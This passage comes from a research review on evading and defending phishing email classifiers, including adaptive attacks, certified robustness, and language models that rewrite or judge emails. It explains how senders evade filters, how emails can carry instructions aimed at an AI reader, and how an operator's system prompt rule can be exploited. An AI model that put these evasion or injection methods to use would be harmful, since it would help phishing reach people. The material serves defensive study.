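Most email test sets are too small to detect this change. Sajad's has about 1,700 legitimate emails, so the expected number of false alarms would rise from about two to five. If each version of the filter were tested on a separate sample, each sample would need about 8,000 legitimate emails to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

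A balanced test set makes the harm to ordinary mail look even smaller. If half the emails are phishing, the same rise in the false-positive rate lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points.

### A pipeline tested on real phishing

*A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud, June 2026) shows both a cost on ordinary mail and a much larger benefit. It describes a system with separate components for an email's text, links, headers and attachments. The text component is a DistilBERT model that sorts emails into legitimate mail, spam and phishing.

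It combines the two main defences. A program cleans emails before both training and classification by removing links and email addresses, replacing lookalike characters, deleting zero-width characters and rejoining words whose letters a sender has spaced out. Training also uses random typos and the fast gradient method, with the same settings as Sajad's.

An early version did well on its ordinary test but caught almost none of the real phishing emails that the researchers had set aside. They then rebuilt the training data:

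- They put about 85% of the real phishing collections into training and kept 369 messages for testing.
- They limited how many emails came from each source, so that no source's vocabulary could dominate.
- They paired difficult phishing emails with nearly identical legitimate ones.
- They kept all variants of a phishing campaign on the same side of the split between training and testing.

| Measure | Early version | Redesigned version |
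|---|---|---|
| Phishing recall, ordinary test | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| False-positive rate | 0.8% | 1.18% |
| Recall on held-out real phishing | 0.8% | 87.3% |

In the organisation with 50,000 emails a day, the redesigned version would flag 186 more legitimate emails a day. If the phishing resembled the ordinary test, the filter would also miss eight more phishing emails, making it worse than the original on both counts. If the phishing resembled the held-out phishing, the filter would catch 873 phishing emails a day instead of eight. This fits the general pattern described in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), that discouraging shortcuts often lowers accuracy on familiar data, but the shortcuts can fail when conditions change.

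The improvement is weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training itself. Ismail and colleagues attribute it mainly to the new data, and they did not test the new data, typos, gradient training and cleaning separately. The held-out emails also came from the same collections as the real phishing in the training data, so recall on phishing from a new source could be lower.

### Twelve tests of invariance

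Ismail and colleagues also checked whether changes that preserve an email's meaning could help it evade the model. They took phishing emails that the model already caught and applied twelve kinds of change to each one. The rule is:

if *f*(*x*) = phishing, then *f*(*t*(*x*)) = phishing for every change *t*

The toy filter would fail this test, because a single misspelling can evade it. Such checks, which software testers call metamorphic tests, need no new labels, and a defender can test for a new kind of attack by writing one more function. The early version of the model failed the test, while the redesigned version let no altered email through.

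The paper does not list the twelve changes. If some of them use lookalike or invisible characters, the cleaning program may restore the original text exactly, and the model would pass without having to be robust.

The tests also never alter legitimate mail, so a filter that flagged everything would pass. Altering legitimate emails in the same way and checking that the model still labels them legitimate would show whether typos or unusual characters cause false alarms. In a separate test with new messages, the model correctly labelled all six legitimate emails, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 39%.

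### Combining the components

The cleaning program removes links and addresses because other components check them. This makes some polite business scams impossible to recognise from the text alone, and Ismail and colleagues found that catching more of them cost an equal amount of precision on legitimate mail. The system therefore combines the components' probabilities:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

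A high probability from one component is enough to flag an email, but low probabilities from several components can also combine into a higher one. Three probabilities of 0.2 combine to 0.49.

The choice of text score strongly affected false positives in a test on 10,677 emails. The original score was one minus the probability that an email was legitimate, which is high for ordinary spam as well as phishing. With this score, the system labelled 58% of the spam as phishing, compared with 0.4% when it used the phishing probability instead. The overall false-positive rate, which counts spam labelled as phishing, fell from 4.4% to 0.5%, while recall fell only from 89.8% to 88.1%.

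These results are preliminary because the link and header scores came from simple substitutes. An even bigger problem is that the threshold set on synthetic emails gave a false-positive rate of about 21% on real ones. At that rate, the organisation would flag more than 10,000 legitimate emails a day, compared with the 186 added by the redesigned text model.

### Who receives the false alarms?

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between senders. Suppose 5% of legitimate emails contain many typos, and a filter flags 2% of these but only 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.2%, but the emails with typos account for about half of the false alarms. People with dyslexia and people writing in a second language could be affected most.

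Training can create this difference. Ismail and colleagues added typos to about a quarter of the phishing emails but only a twelfth of the legitimate ones, so an added typo was three times as common in phishing. If the model learned this ratio, typos would raise the phishing probability of a borderline legitimate email from 0.30 to 0.56. Adding typos to both classes at the same rate would remove this association from the training data.

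Spelling correction can block ordinary mail from people with unusual names. Suppose a customer with the Russian surname Urgant sends the toy filter "Account question Urgant". The phishing probability is 0.43, so the email passes. If a corrector changes the surname to "urgent", the probability rises to 0.65 and the filter blocks it. A list of names to leave uncorrected would help, but it would have to include the names of new customers.

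The effect on non-English mail is largely unknown. Sajad used only English emails, and the pipeline's model splits words using an English vocabulary. An English-only test set would not show, for example, the damage that homoglyph tables can do to Russian words.

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes evidence, from data other than email, that adversarial training can widen differences in accuracy between groups of data. An email provider could check for this by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each language and for emails with many typos.

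### Training time and delay

Adversarial training makes training slower but does not delay incoming mail, because the finished classifier is no larger than an ordinary one. Squeezing adds work to every message. The comparison detector also has to run the classifier once on the original text and once on each squeezed version.

The delay is short for small models. The pipeline's text component took a median of 9.8 milliseconds per email on an ordinary processor, and 95% of emails took no more than 11.3 milliseconds. At the median speed, 50,000 emails a day would take about eight minutes of processor time. A comparison detector with three squeezers would run the model four times per email, taking about 40 milliseconds plus the time for squeezing. Rewriting each message several times with a language model, as Chai and colleagues do, would take far longer.

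Making a model faster can also change its decisions. Ismail and colleagues tried storing their model's numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. One version ran 1.83 times as fast and took up a quarter of the space, but they kept the slower model because the faster one moved some borderline scores by up to 77 points on a 100-point scale.

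## Do the defences hold when the attacker knows them?

Defences usually protect much less well against attacks designed to beat them. Two teams evaded feature squeezing on nearly every image they tried, and a typo corrector lost more than half its accuracy in a similar test. Hardly anyone has run such tests on email. A few methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but only against a defined set of changes.

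### What a proper test requires

Between 2017 and 2020, developers went from almost never testing new defences against adaptive attacks to nearly always doing so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had made the defences reliable. They selected thirteen from leading machine learning conferences, most of them for images, and broke every one. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence instead of designing one for their own.

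An adaptive test has to attack the whole system, including any step that cleans the input. The spelling-correction test in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* was static because the attack software queried the classifier without the corrector.

The attack software must also search for emails that score low after the defence has been applied. Suppose the owner of the toy filter adds a spelling corrector and tests it with software that looks for the lowest phishing probability before correction. The software would choose "Urgent verfiy acount regards", at 0.214, over "Urgent confirm account regards", at 0.475. But the corrector raises the misspelled email to 0.818 and leaves the other at 0.475, so the software would discard the email that evades the filter and keep the one that gets caught. The defence would look strong even if the software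 searched thoroughly. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in several of the original evaluations.

Squeezers such as rounding and spelling correction change their output in jumps, so they give an attacker no useful gradient. A defence that uses them can therefore resist gradient attacks without being robust. To get around this, researchers run the real squeezer but estimate the gradient as if the squeezer had left the input unchanged. If the defence is random, they average the gradient over several runs. A search that uses only the classifier's scores or labels may work where gradients fail.

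Combined defences also need adaptive tests. Many developers had reported that their method worked even better with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Xu and colleagues measured 94.2% accuracy under attack for squeezing plus adversarial training on digits, but they used a static attack, so the accuracy could fall a long way in an adaptive test.

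No single attack broke all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing. If a mail provider's filter withstands a standard attack library, the provider knows only that the filter resists the attacks in that library.

### Two attacks on feature squeezing

*Adversarial Example Defenses* describes the first adaptive attack on feature squeezing. The researchers drew 100 handwritten digits and 100 small photographs at random and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. They searched for the smallest change to each image that would make the classifier mislabel it even after squeezing. To evade the full detector, the altered image also had to produce similar classifier outputs before and after squeezing.

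They measured distortion as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 3.86 is therefore equivalent to switching about 15 of a digit's 784 pixels between black and white. The attack succeeded on every image, with these average distortions:

| Defence | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer brightness values | 3.86 | 0.945 |
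| Median smoothing, two-by-two window | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector using both squeezers | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing made almost no difference. The full detector forced the attacker to make larger changes, but the researchers still considered them small. The classifier's outputs differed by an average of 0.168 for the altered photographs, less than the 0.225 for unaltered ones, so a lower threshold would hardly have helped.

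The same study combined three other detectors unrelated to squeezing. Evading all three at once raised the distortion on photographs only from 0.11 to 0.18, partly because images made to fool one detector often fooled the others.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past squeezing with existing attacks that weren't designed for it, by requiring the classifier to be more confident in the wrong label. If an altered image is only just misclassified, squeezing may restore the correct label. If the classifier is very confident in the wrong label, its outputs before and after squeezing are often nearly the same, which leaves little difference to detect.

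One of these attacks evaded the detector on 24% of digits and 46% of photographs at the confidence setting Xu and colleagues used in their own tests. At the strongest setting, it succeeded on 97% of digits and 100% of photographs. The average distortion rose from 2.29 to 3.80 on digits and from 0.38 to 2.67 on photographs, but most of the altered images still looked like the originals.

### Does squeezing make evasion more expensive?

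Xu and colleagues replied to the first attack by running it on their final detector for digits, which has a lower threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076) and a different classifier. The attack now succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong label counted, and on 44% or 24% when it had to produce a particular one. It took about 20 seconds per image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary version.

They also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount, which often made the digits unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. The attack succeeded at most 1% of the time when changes were limited to 0.3 per pixel, a common choice in research on digits.

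Sharma and Chen's results are consistent with this for digits, because their successful attacks changed some pixels by almost the full range. But on photographs, one of their attacks evaded the detector every time while changing no pixel by more than about 7% of the range. Xu and colleagues did not test their reply on photographs. Squeezing also works unusually well on digits, which email text does not resemble.

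When Xu and colleagues varied the cut-off between black and white at random, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three possible cut-offs at once raised it to 46.5%, but made even larger changes to the images.

### The argument applied to email

To evade a comparison detector, an email has to score below the filter's threshold and have only a small gap between the outputs before and after squeezing. On images, attackers kept this gap small by distorting the image more. In the toy filter, they need no extra changes. Replacing "verify" with "confirm" takes one change, just like misspelling it, and the spelling corrector does not alter "confirm". The phishing probability is 0.475 before and after squeezing, so the gap is zero, and the email passes.

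The owner could add a second squeezer that turns "confirm" back into "verify". The sender could then keep the original wording and add "meeting" twice, which lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.7 and the probability to 0.33. Neither squeezer changes "meeting", so the gap is again zero. More squeezers would block more of these evasions, but each one also makes mistakes on legitimate mail.

Adversarial training makes evasion harder in a different way, by forcing the sender to replace more words. With the equal weights from the earlier example, replacing "confirm" alone leaves the probability at 0.57, and the filter catches the email. The sender has to replace a second word, such as "account", to bring it down to 0.28. The two defences together therefore make the sender change two words instead of one, which is a real but modest improvement.

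### Adaptive tests on text

Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, a typo corrector, protected BERT well in their own test, which allowed one or two edits per sentence. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) attacked the recogniser and BERT together, allowing one edit per word anywhere but the first and last letters. Average accuracy over six language tasks fell from 78.2% to 35.3%. The search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible misspellings, so a more thorough attack would probably lower accuracy further.

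Adversarial training changes the classifier, so an attack tool that queries the trained model tests the whole defence. In the experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, models trained on TextFooler's synonyms still misclassified more than half of the texts when attacked with TextFooler again.

The abstract of *Catch Me If You Can*, an ICML workshop paper on phishing emails, concludes from its experiments that adaptive attackers are difficult to defend against, but gives no success rates. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports that an adaptive search against phishing detectors built on language models succeeded on 6 or 7 of 50 emails for one system and on 13 to 20 of 50 for another.

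Several newer text defences hide or corrupt parts of a text at random and have a model fill in the gaps, to try to remove the attacker's changes. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covered three of these for text classifiers and found no published attack designed to break any of them, although comparable attacks exist for images.

The latest image results suggest that email defences might also protect much less when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents that read web-shop pages. With the page images compressed, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. With random noise added, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

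Training a detector on adaptive attacks helps only partly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second model to check an image classifier's answers, using attacks that tried to fool both models. Adaptive attacks of the same general kind still got past it 51% to 57.5% of the time, while it rejected about 5% of clean images. Attacks that spread their changes over the pixels differently succeeded about 95% of the time on two of the three image collections and 38% of the time on the third.

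An attacker can also target the detector itself. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) introduces a method that alters a text so that the attack detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. People who check these alarms find nothing wrong and may stop trusting the detector. With the toy filter and a gap threshold of 0.4, the harmless note "Urgent acount regards" would raise such an alarm. Correcting the typo changes the probability of each of the two classes by 0.26, for a total gap of 0.52, but the note's phishing probability stays below 0.5, so it passes as legitimate. An attacker could send many such notes before the real phishing email.

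### How far can real senders adapt?

The attacks on image squeezers assumed full knowledge of the classifier and the defence. Ahmed and Pourmoafi think a realistic phishing attacker is much weaker and can change the wording of an email but cannot see the model's weights, training data or confidence scores. Such an attacker can only test messages by sending them to their own account and checking whether they reach the inbox.

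A search of 1,140 attempts, as in one of the runs described earlier, would take 95 hours with one test account if the sender waited five minutes after each message to see whether it reached the inbox. With twenty accounts, it would take just under five hours. Real searches would probably take longer, because the published count comes from software that could see the classifier's scores.

The feedback is also unreliable. A test message may land in the spam folder because of its link or the sending account rather than its wording, and the attacker can't easily tell which. If the provider retrains the filter during the search, earlier results may no longer apply. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered almost completely after retraining on the attacker's spam. But a phishing campaign may need its wording to work for only a few hours, so weekly retraining could come too late.

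Xu and colleagues point out that a provider can also watch for failed attempts and block the accounts that make them. Their image detector flagged 20% to 25% of unsuccessful attacks, compared with 4% to 8% of clean images. If each failed attempt had an independent 20% chance of causing an alarm, ten attempts would cause at least one alarm 89% of the time. At a 4% false-positive rate, ten clean images would cause at least one alarm 34% of the time, so the provider would need to measure the alarm rate over many messages before blocking anyone.

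Some kinds of adaptation need no queries. Anyone can download a spelling corrector and see which words it leaves alone, and a sender who spells every word correctly leaves it nothing to correct. Keeping the corrector secret would therefore give little protection. The sender can also train a substitute classifier and test the wording on that first.

Checks that use information outside the email's text are harder to avoid by rewording. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a detector that identifies who an email claims to be from and checks that claim against a knowledge base. A sender can replace "verify" with a synonym, but an email that impersonates a bank has to name or imitate the bank. The sender could still hide the name from the detector, so this check needs adaptive testing too.

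### Guarantees over a defined set of changes

A defender can break the cycle of attack and defence by proving that no change in a defined set alters the label. For a linear filter, the proof is simple arithmetic. Deleting any one word from "Urgent verify account regards" leaves the equal-weight toy filter's score at 0.27 or higher, so no single deletion can get the email past it. For a neural network, there are usually too many possible changes to check one by one.

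*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to prove that a classifier's label for a film review will not change even if an attacker may replace every word with a listed synonym. The median review had 10^31 possible versions, too many to test individually. The method, interval bound propagation, draws a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms, then calculates a range that contains every output those boxes could produce.

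In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the score is 3 times the first number plus 4 times the second, minus 1.2, and a positive score means phishing.

1. "Verify" is at (0.3, 0.2) and its synonym "confirm" is at (0.2, 0.3).
2. The smallest box containing both runs from 0.2 to 0.3 in each direction.
3. The lowest score in the box is at the corner (0.2, 0.2), where it is 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.2.
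4. This is above zero, so the model labels the email phishing whichever of the two words the sender uses.

The guarantee is conservative, because no word lies at that corner. The two real words score 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the list also includes "check", at (0.1, 0.3), which scores 0.3. The model catches all three words, but the box now reaches (0.1, 0.2), where the score is −0.1, so the proof fails.

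This slack grows from one layer of the network to the next. Jia and colleagues reduce it by training the model to keep the worst loss in the box low, which takes two to four times as long as ordinary training. Checking the guarantees for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while an attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. But *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds become useless on a network as deep as BERT.

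### Encodings that absorb typos

Jones and colleagues built a squeezer that works with BERT and has a guarantee. It replaces each word and its possible typos with one representative word before classification. This is difficult when a typo could come from several words. "Aut", for instance, could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt".

Jones and colleagues merge groups of words only while the gain in the encoding's stability outweighs the loss of information. Putting all words that share a typo into one group would make the encoding perfectly stable but would merge many unrelated words. If two groups share a typo, the typo is assigned to the group with the more common word. Most sentences then have fewer than nine possible encodings, however the attacker misspells them, so the researchers can classify every encoding and calculate the exact accuracy under the worst possible attack.

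The same idea works much less well for synonyms. Jia and colleagues tried grouping every word with its neighbours, the neighbours' neighbours and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Guarantees by majority vote

Random smoothing needs only the network's outputs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with one chosen at random from a list of up to 100 related words, classifies many of these random versions, and takes a majority vote. A word and its synonym have similar lists, so a text and a copy altered with synonyms produce similar random versions and similar votes.

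Let *q*ᵢ be the smallest share of word *i*'s list that also appears in the list of any of its synonyms. If an attacker can replace all *n* words, the phishing label is guaranteed when:

*p*(phishing) − *p*(legitimate) > 2(1 − *q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ)

Here each *p* is the share of votes for that label. Suppose an email has ten replaceable words, each with an overlap of 98%. The attacker can then shift the vote by at most 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percentage points. If 90% of the votes are for phishing, at least about 72% remain, and the email is still classified as phishing. With 40 such words, the limit is about 55 points, so a 90% vote no longer guarantees that classification.

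The lists need to be long enough to overlap but short enough to preserve the meaning. In a test of a small network on film reviews, the guarantee covered 65.6% of reviews with lists of 20 words, 81.2% with lists of 100, and 65.1% with lists of 1,000. With the longest lists, accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell to 67.5%.

### A guarantee tested on email

A guarantee that covers only word substitutions no longer applies if the sender inserts a word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) provides a guarantee that covers insertions, deletions and replacements together, and one of its five tests used real email, from the SpamAssassin collection. The method randomly deletes most of the words in an email and classifies what is left, repeats this many times, and then takes a vote. It builds on *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced random deletion for malware detection.

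If *d* is the share of words deleted, the guarantee covers *r* edits as long as:

*d*^*r* ≥ 1 − (*p*(phishing) − *p*(legitimate))/2

Suppose the method deletes 90% of the words, and the vote is 99% to 1% for phishing. The right-hand side is then 1 − 0.98/2 = 0.51. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, no combination of six edits can change the label, but the guarantee does not extend to seven. An inserted or replaced word can affect a vote only if it survives the deletion, and all six are deleted in 53% of the random versions.

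Six edits is also the most this deletion rate can guarantee, because the right-hand side cannot fall below 0.5. The median email in the test reached this maximum. Deleting 95% of the words would raise the limit to 13 edits, but would leave the classifier only about 11 words of an average 228-word email.

### What the guarantees cost

The table compares accuracy on unaltered text with and without each method. Certified accuracy is the share of texts guaranteed to get the correct label.

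| Method and source | Text | Ordinary model | Protected model | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | Film reviews | 89% | 81% | 74.2%, all listed synonyms |
| Encodings (Jones and colleagues) | Six language tasks | 86.2% | 76.1% | 71.3%, one typo in every word |
| Random substitution with BERT (Ye and colleagues) | Film reviews | 91% | At least 87.4% | 87.4%, all listed synonyms |
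| Random deletion (Huang and colleagues) | Email | 98.02% | 97.81% | Median email: six word edits |

The small loss of accuracy on email, 0.21 points or about five of the 2,378 test emails, is encouraging. But SpamAssassin is an old and easy collection, and the test reports accuracy, not false positives. *RS-Del* lets a defender require more than a simple majority before choosing a label. This could protect legitimate mail, but it would also reduce the number of edits that the guarantee covers for phishing.

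Certified accuracy differs greatly between collections and set-ups. With a small network, Ye and colleagues certified 81.2% of film reviews but only 24.9% of Amazon reviews. The method in the 2022 paper on causal intervention reached 90.6% on Yelp reviews, about seven points above the next best method. On film reviews it reached 76.5%, again the best in its comparison but below the 87.4% that Ye and colleagues had reported for the same collection. The attacker probably had different options in the two papers, so results are comparable only within one paper.

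Voting also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 random versions for each decision and another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee. At the 9.8 milliseconds per email that Ismail and colleagues measured for their text model, 1,000 runs would take about 10 seconds. An organisation with 50,000 emails a day would need about six processors working continuously. The method deletes 90% of each email, so the shorter inputs would reduce these figures.

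A fixed deletion rate works poorly for some emails. For example, deleting 90% of a ten-word message leaves one word on average. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the guarantee to deletion rates that adapt to the input.

### Changes outside the set

Every guarantee depends on a list of allowed changes or a limit on their number, and a sender has no reason to respect either. In the example with two-number embeddings, the proof covered "verify" and "confirm" but not the misspelling "verfiy", which scores −1.4 and evades the model. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't protect against that misspelling. A limit of six edits is also easy to exceed. TextFooler changed 11% of the words in Denis and Meurant's emails, which would be about 25 words in an average SpamAssassin email.

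A method may still give some protection beyond its guarantee, but the amount varies. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) compares four such methods on another task, detecting machine-written text. They reduced the success rate of a synonym attack from 45% to 6–15%. Against human obfuscation, the study's term for a different kind of disguise, the success rate was 18% without a defence and 14–19% with one.

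A guarantee can also give false confidence in a wrong label. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack on certified image classifiers that makes changes larger than the guarantee covers but still hard to notice. The classifier then issues a certificate for the wrong label. An email filter could make the same error with a calmly worded phishing email like the one Sajad's defended classifier labelled legitimate. If the filter also labels most random versions of that email legitimate, it will certify that six further edits would not change the label.

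Longer synonym lists and higher deletion rates can extend the guarantees somewhat, but not to emails that the attacker rewrites completely. Two phishing emails can have the same purpose but share almost no words, and nobody has found a synonym list or edit limit that covers all such pairs without also covering legitimate mail.

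## What changes when language models write and read the emails?

A language model can rewrite a phishing email so that it reads like ordinary business correspondence, with no typos to correct. The new version may share so few words with the original that a limit on edits no longer applies. Language models can also classify incoming email. Recent ones catch old phishing emails almost perfectly, but several fail badly on emails adapted to evade them. Text in an email can also act as an instruction to the model, a weakness that ordinary classifiers lack.

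### Rewriting the whole email

The rewritten toy email, "Please confirm your details today", contains none of the filter's five words. A spelling corrector leaves it unchanged. Adversarial training spreads the weights more evenly across the five words, but this makes no difference because none of the email's words has a weight.

The Washington State University poster *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* compares rewriting phishing emails with a language model to making simpler changes to them. The researchers ran the model on their own computer and used it to turn the emails into polished, professional ones. The last column is calculated from the detection rates.

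| Change to the phishing email | Detection rate | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.70% | 3 |
| Text added at the end | 99.00% | 10 |
| Text added at the start | 95.90% | 41 |
| Whole email rewritten | 88.00% | 120 |

The poster describes the position-based attacks as the strongest, but rewriting was much stronger in its own figures. The poster suggests that the detector depends heavily on the first words of an email. Text added at the end may have had so little effect for a simpler reason. DistilBERT, one of the models on the poster, can process only 512 word pieces at a time, so it may never have received text added to the end of a long email.

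The poster doesn't give the number of emails attacked, and it lists adversarial training only as future work. It also leaves repeated rewriting with detector feedback for later, so 88% is not a worst case. In Denis and Meurant's small test, ChatGPT's rewrites all failed without guidance, but all succeeded after three rounds guided by LIME.

### Rewritten emails against deployed filters

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, tested filters that organisations use. They had GPT-4o rewrite 600 phishing emails from the Nazario collection, keeping the original request but removing urgency, deadlines and sums of money. A second set of rewrites used a prompt with three worked examples. The table shows how many of the 600 emails each filter missed.

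| Filter | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |
| Logistic regression with TF-IDF | 31 (5.2%) | 85 (14.2%) | 140 (23.3%) |

The percentages here differ from the paper's recall figures, which divide by the wrong totals. The paper prints Gmail's recall in the last column as 83.0%, but 117 misses out of 600 give a recall of 80.5%.

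Part of the loss may arise because the Nazario emails have been public for years. Gmail may recognise the originals or close copies, and any thorough rewrite would remove that advantage.

Some rewrites may also be less effective as phishing. Afane and colleagues argue that a calm tone makes recipients more trusting, but they did not test this on people. Their second collection consists mainly of scams that promise large sums of money, so a rewrite that can't mention money loses the promise meant to attract the recipient. Gmail missed 4 of the 400 original scams, 49 after plain rewriting and 51 after rewriting with examples.

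Even so, the effect is in the same direction across filters. It also appears in an older experiment cited by *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT.

### Training on rewritten emails

The obvious remedy is to add rewritten emails to the training data, as Afane and colleagues did with rewrites by GPT-4 and Llama 3. A support vector machine's accuracy on rewritten phishing emails rose by 12.86%, to 94.40%, and two other classifiers gained between 10% and 11%. However, all the test emails were phishing, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The method is also closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training, because the rewrites were not chosen to raise the classifier's loss.

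Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, included legitimate mail in their tests. They trained a small recurrent network with 4.5 million parameters on the correct labels and on the probabilities that a larger model, MobileBERT, gave to the same emails. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

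| Training emails | Test emails | Accuracy | Phishing recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 97.58% | 97.21% | 2% |
| Real | Generated | 89.57% | 98.33% | 18% |
| Generated | Real | 90.05% | 98.24% | 17% |
| Generated | Generated | 95.76% | 95.84% | 4% |
| Both | Both | 97.01% | 95.42% | 2% |

The detector trained on real mail caught the generated phishing, but its accuracy fell because it flagged about 18% of the legitimate emails in the generated set. That set includes legitimate emails written by language models, so an organisation whose staff draft their emails with one could see many more false alarms.

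Training on both real and generated mail largely solved this. Half the emails in the mixed test were generated, so the detector labelled at least 94.0% of the generated emails correctly, even if all its errors were in that half. That is 4.5 points better than with training on real mail alone, although the mixed training set was also twice as large.

Even a bigger model needed training on both real and generated mail. ModernBERT, with 149 million parameters, scored 99.17% on real mail but 87.31% on generated mail after training on real mail only. Replacing real emails with generated ones is risky too. A simpler version of the small network, trained only on generated mail, caught just 51.19% of real phishing.

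None of these tests includes an adaptive attack. The generated emails in training and testing also came from the same collection, so the results don't show how well the detector would work on emails from a different language model or emails rewritten in a different way. In Afane and colleagues' test, putting three examples in the prompt nearly tripled the number of emails Gmail missed.

### Language models as classifiers

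A mail provider can also ask a general-purpose language model whether an email is phishing. The model needs only a prompt that describes the task, not training on labelled emails.

The December 2025 study *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, models from 2024 and 2025 that have since been superseded. The researchers selected 200 phishing emails that all three models had caught, had GPT-4o rewrite them in professional language, and kept the 189 usable versions. They measured false-positive rates on a separate set of 170 legitimate emails in English.

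| Model | Attack success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% (8 of 189) | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% (24 of 189) | 2.4% |
| Grok-3 | 0% (0 of 189) | 24.1% |

Grok-3's perfect result is much less impressive given its false alarms. The more robust a model was, the more false positives it produced, so the models may differ mainly in how readily they call an email phishing.

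False alarms rose further when the researchers translated the emails. Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate averaged 24.1% across Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, ten times its rate in English. The study's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10–40%, which don't match these results. The rewriting attack was also static, since GPT-4o wrote each version once and got no feedback on whether it worked.

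### A rule that the sender can satisfy

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with ten system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. A language model wrote all the test emails, 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate, and the phishing emails contained real malicious links. GPT-4o-mini let through anywhere from under 1% to 97% of the phishing emails, depending on the prompt.

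Telling the models in general terms to be cautious didn't solve the problem. On average across all the models, a prompt that put security first let through only 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate mail. Litvak then wrote a narrower prompt that told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. This works on ordinary phishing, where the two usually differ. But a sender can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both, and 73 of the phishing emails used a single domain in this way.

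| Model | General prompts: recall (false positives) | Domain rule: recall, other phishing | Domain rule: recall, matching domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% (51.7%) | 87.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% (70.2%) | 92.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% (11.1%) | 81.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% (15.1%) | 98.7% | 30.1% |

The rule had much the same effect as giving one word most of the weight in the toy filter. Litvak examined 281 of the longer explanations models gave when they let through phishing emails with matching domains, and 98% cited the matching domains as a sign of legitimacy. Average recall on these emails was 43.1% with the rule and 81.2% with a minimal prompt that didn't mention domains.

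The rule also depends on an unusual feature of the test set, in which 98.4% of the legitimate emails had matching domains. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails that linked to other domains, such as those of document-sharing and meeting tools, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89.

A prompt that let the model override the rule when something else looked suspicious raised GPT-4o-mini's recall on matching domains to 76.7%, with 8.2% false positives, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 block 51.9% of legitimate mail. Litvak concludes that prompts alone can't close the gap and that the model needs outside information, such as a domain's age. The most direct test of this is weak, because it reran ten emails that had already evaded the same three models under the same prompt. The reasoning is still sound, because nothing in the text of an email reliably shows who registered a domain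 or when.

### Emails adapted to the model

Some language models work as agents that judge email and can also reply, follow links or provide information on the user's behalf. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six agents built on models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six safely handled every phishing email from older public collections.

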